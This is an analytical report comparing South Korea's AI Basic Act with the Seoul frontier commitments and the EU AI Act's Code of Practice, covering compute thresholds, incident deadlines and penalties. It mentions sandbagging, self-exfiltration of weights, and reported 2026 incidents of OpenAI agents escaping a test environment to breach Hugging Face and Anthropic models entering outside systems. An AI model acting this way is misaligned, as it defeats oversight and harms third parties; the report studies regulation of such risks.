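# South Korean, Japanese and Chinese AI rules compared with the Western frontier safety template

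## What the frontier safety template requires

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Since 2024 the large American developers and the European Union have converged on one way of governing them. A developer writes down how it will look for severe dangers, tests each new model for them, sets a limit in advance on how much danger is acceptable, adds safeguards as a model nears that limit, and reports on what it did.

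The frontier safety template consists of the developer duties common to two documents. The first is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which AI companies made voluntarily at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The second is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU Code), which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU AI Act.

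The template covers catastrophic risks, chiefly help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. A safety framework is a developer's written policy for identifying and responding to these risks. Its limits are usually capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Regulators also use compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. Computation is a poor measure of danger, but a developer can count it before anyone has tested the model.

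Three East Asian governments have produced instruments of their own over the same period.

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a binding law, passed by the National Assembly in December 2024 and in force since 22 January 2026. Article 32 sets safety duties for very large systems ("high-performance AI"), and other articles cover AI in sensitive fields such as health, energy or lending ("high-impact AI"). A presidential enforcement decree supplies the details, and the government can change it without a vote in parliament.

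Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the act has applied in full since 1 September 2025. It sets no penalties for developers, and the government relies mainly on soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and plans that state expectations without legal penalties.

TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, published the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025. The framework is also soft law, although China has binding rules on particular AI services.

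How closely the South Korean, Japanese and Chinese rules follow the template matters partly because of lock-in. Once laws, firms and institutions in every large jurisdiction have adapted to one design, that design is hard to replace even if someone finds a better one.

### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea hosted the Seoul summit together, so the label "Western" fits the template only loosely. On 21 May 2024 the two governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists eleven North American or European signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The other five were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from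 the United Arab Emirates. No Japanese company signed. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was updated with more names on 7 February 2025, and later signatories include the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025, but not all of them did. The commitments are set out in eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Five paragraphs cover identifying, assessing and managing risks. One covers accountability and commits companies to assigning roles and resources and keeping their internal governance under review. The other two cover transparency. Companies publish how they carry out the commitments, unless doing so would raise the risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public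 benefit. They share more sensitive details with trusted parties, such as the government of the country where they are headquartered.

Paragraph II contains the most important requirements. A company must set thresholds at which the severe risks of a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and then monitor how close its models come to them. It has to explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It can define the thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of deployment, so long as someone can tell whether a model has crossed them.

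Companies promise to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. "In the extreme", they promise not to develop or deploy it at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below them. The UK government featured this promise prominently in its announcement, and it is the boldest in the text, but it is only as strict as the thresholds each company sets for itself. The signatories also reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve" as long as they explain the change publicly, so a company that raises a threshold shortly before a launch and publishes its reasons has arguably kept its promise.

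Other parts are less strict than they first appear. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs, qualifying testing during training, the use of outside evaluations and the role of home governments in setting thresholds. The companies also never specify which severe risks they mean. At the end of the same summit, ministers from 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds and, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, gave the building of biological and chemical weapons as an example of such a risk. But their statement was about future work, and no company signed it.

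### From the EU AI Act to the Code

The EU route starts from a statute, the AI Act, which has a category called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the consolidated text current to 27 July 2026, lists two ways a model can fall into this category. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The second is for the Commission to designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission can change the FLOP threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or hardware have made it outdated.

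Developers of such models (the Act calls them providers) owe four duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reprints. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. They must also give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties also apply to developers who release their models openly. This matters for Chinese companies that let anyone download their models.

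The four duties in Article 55 don't specify how much testing is enough or when a risk is too high. Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a developer can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A developer who doesn't sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance and have the Commission assess them. Developers must therefore meet the duties whether or not they sign. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the text of the safety chapter, also states in its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

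In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. By that count, nine of the original sixteen Seoul companies have accepted the safety chapter. Meta, Naver, Samsung, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are not on the list. Any of them that places a qualifying model on the EU market must still meet the Article 55 duties and prove compliance another way.

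### The ten commitments

The safety chapter turns the four statutory duties into ten commitments, ordered by the stages of a model's life. Commitment 1 requires a safety framework, in which the developer describes its risk tiers, the safeguards each tier would require, and when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The framework also states whether governments or other outsiders influence the developer's decisions to proceed. The developer must finalize the framework at least two weeks before the model reaches the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it. The developer must review the framework every twelve months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that it no longer works.

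Under Commitment 2 the developer identifies the systemic risks of the model. Part of this is open-ended, and the examples to consider run from infrastructure failures to the concentration of power. Four risks, however, are on every developer's list whether or not it thinks them likely:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, which includes significantly lowering the barriers for people who want such weapons.
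- Loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning help with large and sophisticated attacks, for instance through automated discovery of software vulnerabilities.
- Harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among people who take high-stakes decisions.

Three of the four risks match the usual list of catastrophic risks, but the fourth, manipulation, threatens elections and rights more directly than it threatens lives.

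Under Commitment 3, which covers analysis, the developer collects background information, evaluates the model, works out how each harm could come about, estimates its probability and severity, and keeps monitoring after release. The appendix on evaluation requires testers to draw out at least as much dangerous ability as a realistic attacker could, and to guard against "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms because it detects a test. Samwald and colleagues say 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must test the model as well as the developer's own team, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified.

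Commitment 4 covers the decision itself. For each of the four named risks, the developer defines measurable tiers based on model capabilities, at least one of which must lie above what the model can currently do. The developer then adds a safety margin for testing errors and possible safeguard failures, and proceeds with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The Code prescribes the form of the limits in some detail but lets the company decide how high to set them, provided it justifies its choice in writing to a regulator.

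Commitments 5 and 6 cover safeguards on the model's behaviour and security. The behavioural safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The security safeguards must protect the model from theft by at least insiders and a non-state team of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. A developer can skip the security commitment if a more capable model is already available for anyone to download, since a thief would then have little reason to steal the developer's model.

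The remaining commitments cover paperwork and organisation, and involve most of the developer's contact with the regulator. Under Commitment 7, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release. The report contains the developer's reasons for finding the risk acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would fail, the evaluation results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with a few exceptions. Commitment 8 requires clear responsibility for risk at every level of the company and a culture in which staff can raise concerns without retaliation.

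Commitment 9 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights (the learned numbers that make it work) out of secure storage. It has ten days to report a death and fifteen to report serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Under Commitment 10, the developer must keep detailed documentation for at least ten years. It must also publish summaries of its framework and reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks.

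### Enforcement by late 2026

The Article 55 duties have applied since August 2025, but there were no sanctions for breaching them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Models already on the market before August 2025 have a longer transition period.

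The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Chinese firms were among the recipients, though the Commission has not published names. It is unclear whether the EU is already applying the template to Chinese firms, because the accounts differ on what the Commission asked. Arab48 describes replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. Mondaq reports that the Commission sent safety questions to some of the most advanced developers and a separate set of questions, on copyright and training data, to the 30-odd companies. If Mondaq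 is right, the Chinese recipients may not have been asked about catastrophic risk.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found three cases in which its own models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. The European Commission considered the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and demanded more, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In early November it sent specific questions to both firms. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had been reporting incidents but that her officials lacked an overall view and had learned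 of some cases from the press. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

It is disputed whether the Act applies to these incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and specialists cited by Hardwareluxx think the exemption covers what happened. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The dispute matters because the template is meant to catch dangers before release, which is when the 2026 incidents happened.

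The EU has so far used its enforcement powers only to ask questions. In mid-October Hardwareluxx reported no finding of a breach and no sanction. Virkkunen described formal investigations in November as a possible next step, and later that month *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were pressing EU leaders to back full enforcement.

### Nine points of comparison

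Nine questions are enough to compare either text with a rule from elsewhere. The table has separate columns for the AI Act and the Code because much of what people call "the EU rules" for frontier models appears only in the Code, which is voluntary.

| | Seoul commitments (voluntary) | AI Act (binding) | EU Code (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Signature; models that match or exceed the most advanced | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Signature, for models in the Act's category |
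| 2. Named catastrophic risks | None, only "severe risks" | None in Article 55, only "systemic risks" | Weapons (CBRN), loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation |
| 3. Limits set in advance | Thresholds of the company's choosing | None in Article 55 | Measurable capability tiers of the company's choosing |
| 4. Written framework | Yes, public | None in Article 55 | Yes, in full to the AI Office |
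| 5. Model evaluation | Yes, including before deployment | Yes, with adversarial testing | Yes, with detailed quality rules |
| 6. Incident reporting | No | Yes, "without undue delay" | Yes, within 2 to 15 days |
| 7. Duty to halt | Yes, if risk cannot stay below the threshold | None in Article 55; the Commission can restrict a model | Yes, until the risk is acceptable |
| 8. Outside scrutiny | "As appropriate" | The AI Office | The AI Office and independent evaluators |
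| 9. Penalties | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None of its own |

The Code is stricter than the Seoul commitments on most points, but it requires less public disclosure. Seoul signatories promised to publish information by default and withhold it only as an exception, while Code signatories must publish a summary only where systemic risk makes one necessary. Every Code signatory reports to the AI Office, whereas the Seoul text refers each company to its home government, which is the Chinese government for Zhipu and the South Korean government for Naver. This leaves plenty of room for countries to apply the same Seoul wording differently.

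Article 55, in the middle column, does not require developers to write a framework, set limits in advance, commit to halting or use independent evaluators. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers to have very capable models tested externally, but the explicit requirement is in the Code. An Asian country could therefore copy the binding part of European law exactly and still lack limits set in advance and a duty to halt, the two points that most distinguish the template from ordinary product-safety rules. Testing and incident reports are already familiar from the regulation of medicines and aircraft. However, the Commission will probably judge developers outside the Code by whether their methods are as good as those in the Code, which would give the voluntary text some binding effect in practice, though no decision has yet tested this.

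### Three senses of "adopt"

Claims that a country has adopted the template can mean quite different things.

The weakest form of similarity between rules is shared wording. The Seoul text defines frontier AI by capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and the AI Act uses the same phrase for high-impact capabilities. Shared phrases suggest that drafters read each other's work or drew on a common source, but they are easy to copy and don't show what a developer has to do.

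Two rules have the same function if they make a developer take the same step at the same point, even if they are worded differently. For example, Seoul's "thresholds" and the Code's "systemic risk tiers" both require a company to decide how much danger is too much before it knows how its next model will score. A rule that refers to risk assessment throughout still has a different function if it lets the developer choose its limits after seeing the results.

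Two instruments have the same legal force if someone can compel the step and punish a refusal to a similar degree under each. The template's own two sources differ in force, because a company that breaks a Seoul commitment loses some reputation, whereas one that fails its duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act risks a fine of 3% of turnover. A difference in force therefore cannot by itself show that an Asian instrument follows a separate design. It does affect how much safety the instrument provides. A developer may well keep a voluntary limit for years while its models are nowhere near it, and complying only becomes a burden when a finished model crosses it.

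## South Korea and the case that Asia is adopting the template

The best evidence that Asia is adopting the frontier safety template is South Korea's AI Basic Act, which sets safety duties for the most capable models. Two days before the act took effect in January 2026, officials at the Ministry of Science and ICT said those duties were the first in the world to be written into law, The Korea Herald reported. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters that the point was not to boast. "We're approaching this from the most basic level of global consensus," he said.

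On this account, South Korea gave legal force to steps that other governments and the leading developers had already accepted. Shortly after the act took effect, vice minister Ryu Je-myung added a commercial reason. In a post quoted in ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다* (2026), he argued that trustworthy safeguards are becoming a global norm, so Korean companies that want to sell abroad need to be able to provide them regardless of what Korean law requires.

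Recent history fits the ministry's account. South Korea co-hosted the summit that produced the Seoul commitments, and Naver and Samsung signed them. MSIT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the ministry looked at the European and Californian compute thresholds before settling on its own. Choi, Song and colleagues at South Korea's AI Safety Institute have translated and annotated the EU Code for Korean readers in *범용인공지능모델 실천강령 안내서*. According to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), the act also applies outside the country, so OpenAI or Anthropic could owe the same duties as Naver. By November 2026, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) had grouped South Korea with the EU, California, New York and Australia as places where legal duties are replacing self-regulation. If that grouping is right, South Korea turned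 the Seoul commitments into binding law in under two years.

The claim to be first is true only in a narrow sense. The duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act had applied since August 2025, and the ministry itself had cited a Californian law on frontier AI. The ministry can defend its wording because neither the EU nor California is a country, and the European Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026. But when critics complained that South Korea was regulating too early, Ryu answered that the EU, China and California already had AI rules and that it was wrong to call South Korea the first. His answer fits the adoption view better than the ministry's claim does, because a country can only adopt rules that already exist elsewhere.

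### What Article 32 requires

The AI Basic Act is mainly a law to promote industry. The Act's English table of contents from KLRI (2026), the institute that translates Korean statutes, lists 46 articles, and 17 of them concern developing AI and fostering the businesses that use it. Only Article 32 sets safety duties for very large systems.

Article 32 requires the companies it covers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life cycle, from development through operation. They must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’* reported that the duty was introduced because highly advanced AI might slip out of control, which is one of the template's catastrophic risks. But Article 32 does not list specific dangers to look for, and it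 does not tell companies to test for loss of control or for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

The enforcement decree settles which systems the article covers. The president signed it on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology closes consultation*, and it took effect with the act the next day. A system must meet all of these conditions:

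- Compute: its cumulative training computation is 10^26 FLOP or more.
- Technology: it uses the most advanced AI technology.
- Risk: it could have a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

The EU presumes that a model trained with a large amount of computation is dangerous enough to regulate. South Korea's equivalent rules apply only if a model passes a computation threshold and also meets a separate criterion for danger.

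High-impact AI is a separate category, with its own duties in Articles 33 to 35, and it depends on how a system is used. Kyunghyang Shinmun counts ten areas, including energy, drinking water, medical care, nuclear power, criminal investigation, hiring, loan screening and transport. The government also considers how serious the risk is and whether a human makes the final decision. A hiring tool that recommends candidates falls outside the category if personnel staff make the choice. The ministry gave the example of a self-driving car at level 4 or above, which needs no human driver under set conditions, as high-impact AI. A bank that let a frontier model decide on loans would be using high-impact AI, but that use would not affect whether the model was high-performance AI under Article 32.

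South Korea and the EU both regulate AI by application and by training compute. The EU's AI Act has rules for AI in fields such as recruitment and health care, and it also has the 10^25 FLOP presumption for general-purpose models. The Korea Herald, however, described the EU as regulating AI by application and presented the compute threshold as what sets South Korea apart.

### How large a model has to be

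A common estimate of the computation that goes into training a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) that are active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens, which are fragments of text roughly the size of a short word. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so N can be much smaller than the headline size of the model.

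A model with 300 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens gives

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is 3.6 times the European threshold and 36% of the Korean one. The developer would have to meet the four duties of Article 55 in the EU but would have no duties under Article 32 in South Korea, however dangerous the model was. To reach 10^26 FLOP, the developer would need about 56 trillion tokens with the same number of active parameters, or about 830 billion active parameters with the same data.

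The estimate leaves out what developers do after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the scores it receives. The ministry wants to count this work too. But even if the developer in the example used as much computation for later training as for the main run, the total would be 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, still below the Korean threshold.

### Which models qualify

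The Korea Herald reported in January 2026 that the government believed no existing model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria. Public estimates make it hard to believe that no model had reached the computation threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation behind large models, puts xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This outside estimate could well be off, but it would have to be five times too high for Grok 4 to fall below the Korean threshold.

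Officials have not made clear which condition excludes such models. Ryu said that no superintelligent AI with cumulative computation of around 10^26 FLOP currently exists. Kyunghyang Shinmun likewise reported the government as saying that no model in the world reaches the threshold. Both statements rely on the compute condition, where the ministry's position is weakest. SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥* described a broader judgement, in which the ministry considers computation together with design purpose and degree of risk.

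The technology condition is an unlikely explanation, since a company that trains a model with five times the threshold computation is probably not using outdated methods. If Epoch is roughly right, the risk condition must be what keeps such a model outside the duty. Ryu's description of the duty supports this reading. He called it a provision for the sudden arrival of AI at the level of superintelligence, which he said even the leading global developers had not reached. If officials see a "broad and serious" risk only in AI close to superintelligence, no model of 2025 would qualify, no matter how much computation went into it. The ministry's announcement of the draft decree also supports this reading, because it provided for further risk factors even after a system passed the compute threshold.

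On this reading, Article 32 is partly circular. It requires a developer to look for risks only once someone has concluded that the system carries a broad and serious one. A developer could train a model on 5 × 10^26 FLOP, sincerely believe it is harmless and never run the assessment that might have changed its mind. Under the AI Act, the same model would be presumed to belong in the regulated category. Article 33 of the Korean statute provides a formal procedure for confirming whether a system counts as high-impact AI, but the statute's table of contents shows no equivalent for Article 32.

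The ministry may have had different figures for training computation. Developers rarely publish theirs, and a regulator might reasonably decline to impose duties based on a third party's estimate. In that case the ministry could ask the developers, and South Korea would then have a measurable trigger much like California's. 김 restated the three conditions in mid-November 2026 without naming any model that met them.

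### The draft notification of August 2026

Article 32 leaves the practical method of compliance to a ministerial notification, which is a binding rule one level below the decree. In August 2026 the ministry was taking comments on a draft. BSA (2026), the Business Software Alliance, submitted a detailed response. Its members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere and IBM, which all signed the Seoul commitments, and Amazon Web Services, whose parent company, Amazon, also signed. BSA wrote to object and concentrated on the parts it disliked, so the draft may cover risk assessment more fully than the letter suggests.

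The draft defines risk as the possibility and severity of harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights at any point in the AI life cycle. It counts all training-related computation toward the compute threshold, explicitly including data preprocessing and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a purpose). A company may leave out computation that did not "substantially contribute" to better performance, but the draft doesn't define that phrase.

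The duties fall on the developer of a qualifying system and on any company whose "substantial modification" turns an ordinary system into a qualifying one. BSA objects to the second part. Suppose one company trains a model on 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 6 × 10^24. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, just over the threshold. If the system also met the technology and risk conditions, the second company would have every duty in Article 32, including assessing the original training, which it did not do and may know little about. The first company would have none. BSA proposes that a company that modifies a model should be responsible only for the risks its own changes create. That seems fair to the second company, but unless the first company also had duties, nobody would be responsible for the risks from the other 94% of the training.

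The rules on incidents are the most concrete part of the draft. A safety incident occurs when a fault in an AI system, or something similar, makes a risk materialise or seriously harms public safety. The company must report the incident within 24 hours of learning of it. It must then describe its first response within seven days of that report and explain the outcome within fifteen days of the same report. The final account must cover the cause, the extent of the damage, the removal of any remaining danger and a plan to prevent a repeat.

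The shortest deadline in the EU Code is two days. California gives developers fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. BSA cites the European and Californian deadlines to argue that the Korean ones are too short, and adds that a company may need more than fifteen days to find the root cause of a failure. Its European example is Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems rather than frontier models but sets deadlines similar to the Code's. BSA also complains that the Korean draft doesn't say whether its 24-hour period begins when a company suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has occurred, or confirms it. BSA wants the period to start at confirmation.

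BSA has good reason to call the definitions too loose. Fundamental rights in the Korean constitution include property, privacy, reputation and the choice of occupation, so a chatbot's false statement about someone could in theory trigger the 24-hour deadline. Companies might respond by reporting trivial errors, or by listing fewer risks in their assessments so that fewer events count as a risk coming true. BSA proposes counting only death, serious injury and large property damage, which would probably be too narrow for frontier models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody died, and the money lost might not have met a threshold for property damage. The Californian definition, which BSA quotes in a footnote, also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. BSA's proposal omits such cases.

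BSA mainly asks the ministry to postpone the notification. It belongs to a study group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations that the ministry set up in March 2026 to look for improvements to the act. BSA expects the group to consider whether training computation is still the right measure, whether Article 32 should apply to models or to the systems that companies build from them, and which companies should bear the duties. BSA argues that if the ministry fixes the details first, companies will prepare documents and procedures that they soon have to redo. The ministry's January position weakens this argument, because under it no model anywhere qualifies and no company would have to prepare anything yet. BSA's members evidently think this could change.

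The ministry does not appear to have issued the notification by mid-November 2026. 김 cited only the act and the decree when describing the Korean duties that month. Non-binding guidance exists, but until a notification is in force, a company that qualified would have a legal duty to manage risk without binding rules on how to do it.

### South Korea on the nine points

The table applies the nine questions from the comparison of the Seoul commitments, the AI Act and the EU Code.

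| | South Korea | Compared with the template |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | 10^26 FLOP or more, most advanced technology, and risk of a broad and serious effect | Narrower |
| 2. Named catastrophic risks | None; life, physical safety and fundamental rights | Missing, as in the Seoul text and Article 55 |
| 3. Limits set in advance | None among the duties | Missing |
| 4. Written framework | A risk management system, with results to the minister | Partial; no duty to publish |
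| 5. Model evaluation | Risk assessment over the life cycle | Partial; no adversarial testing |
| 6. Incident reporting | Monitoring and response in force; reports within 24 hours, 7 days and 15 days in the draft | Partial; stricter than the EU Code if the draft takes effect |
| 7. Duty to halt | None among the duties | Missing |
| 8. Outside scrutiny | The science minister | Partial; no independent evaluators |
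| 9. Penalties | Up to 30 million won, after a corrective order | Far lower than in the EU |

South Korea's rules include the parts of the template that resemble ordinary safety regulation. Developers must assess their products, reduce the risks they find, monitor for accidents and report to the authorities. The rules include neither limits set in advance nor a duty to halt, so a developer can decide how much risk reduction is enough after it has seen the results, when the model is finished and the launch date is close. The Seoul commitments, which Naver and Samsung signed, require both the limits and a duty to halt.

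Article 32 is therefore closest to Article 55 of the AI Act, which has the same two gaps. Article 32 requires less, since Article 55 also covers adversarial testing and cybersecurity. Supporters of the adoption view are right that South Korea has made part of the template law, but they overstate the case when they treat that part as the whole. In Europe, the voluntary Code covers what Article 55 leaves out. South Korea has no such document attached to Article 32, though the study group could still recommend one.

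Oddly, South Korea's rules could let the public learn more about how a company manages a loan-screening tool than about how it manages a frontier model. Under the November 2025 draft of the decree, companies responsible for high-impact AI had to post their risk management and user protection measures on their websites, except for trade secrets, and keep the records for five years. For frontier models, Article 32 requires a submission to the minister but no equivalent publication.

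### Penalties and the ministry's reply

The obvious objection to counting South Korea as an adopter is that breaking Article 32 costs almost nothing. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), and the ministry can impose it only on a company that has ignored an order to correct the problem. The EU's fixed maximum is €15 million, several hundred times higher, and its alternative maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company that can afford to train a model on 10^26 FLOP, the Korean fine is negligible next to the training budget.

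The ministry also promised a grace period on fines of at least a year from January 2026, which Korean officials say they may extend depending on international standards and market conditions. The Korea Herald reported that the ministry would not investigate or sanction companies during this period. ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선* (2026) adds an exception for serious cases such as deaths or grave human rights violations. The grace period is weaker evidence against the adoption view than the size of the fine, because the EU allowed a similar year without sanctions under Article 55.

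The law may also be hard to enforce against foreign developers, which make most of the models likely to reach the threshold. Article 36 requires some of them to appoint a domestic representative, and the draft decree's criteria included a million daily users in South Korea and annual sales of a trillion won. Even so, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported doubts that the government could easily regulate foreign services such as Grok, which was then in trouble over sexual deepfakes of children.

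Ryu answered such objections by saying that the ruling and opposition parties had agreed on the minimum necessary safeguards. He compared the trust provisions to a car's brakes, to be used only when life or fundamental rights are at stake. He said the safety duty covers a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, but that the technology moves so fast that it could arrive at any time. Kim was more modest about the law as a whole, telling reporters that "the legislation didn't pass because it's perfect" and describing it as a foundation for further discussion. SBS quoted him as saying that the National Assembly itself had likened the act to a vehicle setting off with its doors open, and that work on amendments would continue alongside enforcement.

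Having a law ready before the danger arrives has some merit. The template rests on the same idea, and it is easier to raise a fine in an existing statute than to pass a new statute after an accident. But Ryu's defence depends on his claim that no model had reached 10^26 FLOP. If Grok 4 had already passed that threshold in the summer of 2025, then by his own description the kind of model the duty was meant for existed before the duty took effect. The ministry would then have to apply Article 32 or concede that the threshold doesn't identify the models it is worried about.

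Spending is another test of how seriously a government takes outside scrutiny. The science ministry's 2027 budget plan gives more than 6 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion to AI safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1, according to figures obtained by the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee and reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). A large gap is unsurprising because infrastructure costs far more than inspectors do. Still, the minister is the only outside party who receives anything under Article 32, and his staff need people who can tell a good risk assessment from a bad one. In Seoul Shinmun's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026), the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, stressed responsible development over slowing down. The article's headline includes the words "South Korea has no room to slow down."

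### Pressure to amend the act

Calls to amend the act began before it took effect, and much of the pressure has been to make it less burdensome. In December 2025 BSA, a technology trade group, urged the government to suspend all the regulatory provisions in Articles 31 to 36, including the frontier duties. It also asked that the ministry need reasonable grounds to open an investigation and a court's permission to inspect a company's premises. CCIA (2025), another technology trade group, complained that the law uses the term "AI business" so broadly that developers and the companies that deploy their products cannot tell which duties are theirs.

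The Washington think tank ITIF made a more basic criticism in *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025). It praised the parts of the act that support industry but argued that compute thresholds, labelling rules and high-impact designations create paperwork without making companies more accountable. The criticism has some force for Article 32, because a company could submit a thorough report on a dangerous model and then release it without breaking any listed duty. But ITIF's point also supports the template's stricter parts, since limits set in advance and a duty to halt would require the company to act on the report's findings.

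Civil society groups want the law to do more. Kim Ha-na, who chairs the digital information committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun, told Kyunghyang Shinmun that the act gives no rights to people affected by AI systems and should ban some uses, as the EU does. Her concerns are about rights and manipulation, and she did not ask for tougher frontier duties.

Frontier safety is a small part of the Korean debate. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries about the act by September 2026. Of these, 212 concerned transparency, mostly how to label AI-generated content. Companies were also confused about what counts as high-impact AI, and the ministry is revising its guidelines on that question. The focus on these issues makes sense if no company believes that Article 32 applies to it.

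The latest amendments appear not to have changed the frontier duties. The National Assembly passed them on 30 December 2025, three weeks before the act took effect. Some changes applied from 22 January 2026 and the rest from 21 July, when a revised decree also took effect. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes changes to the national AI strategy committee, support for skilled workers, public procurement and access for disadvantaged groups, which now include job seekers, farmers and fishers. The three extra articles in KLRI's table of contents concern help with the cost of AI services and support for research institutes.

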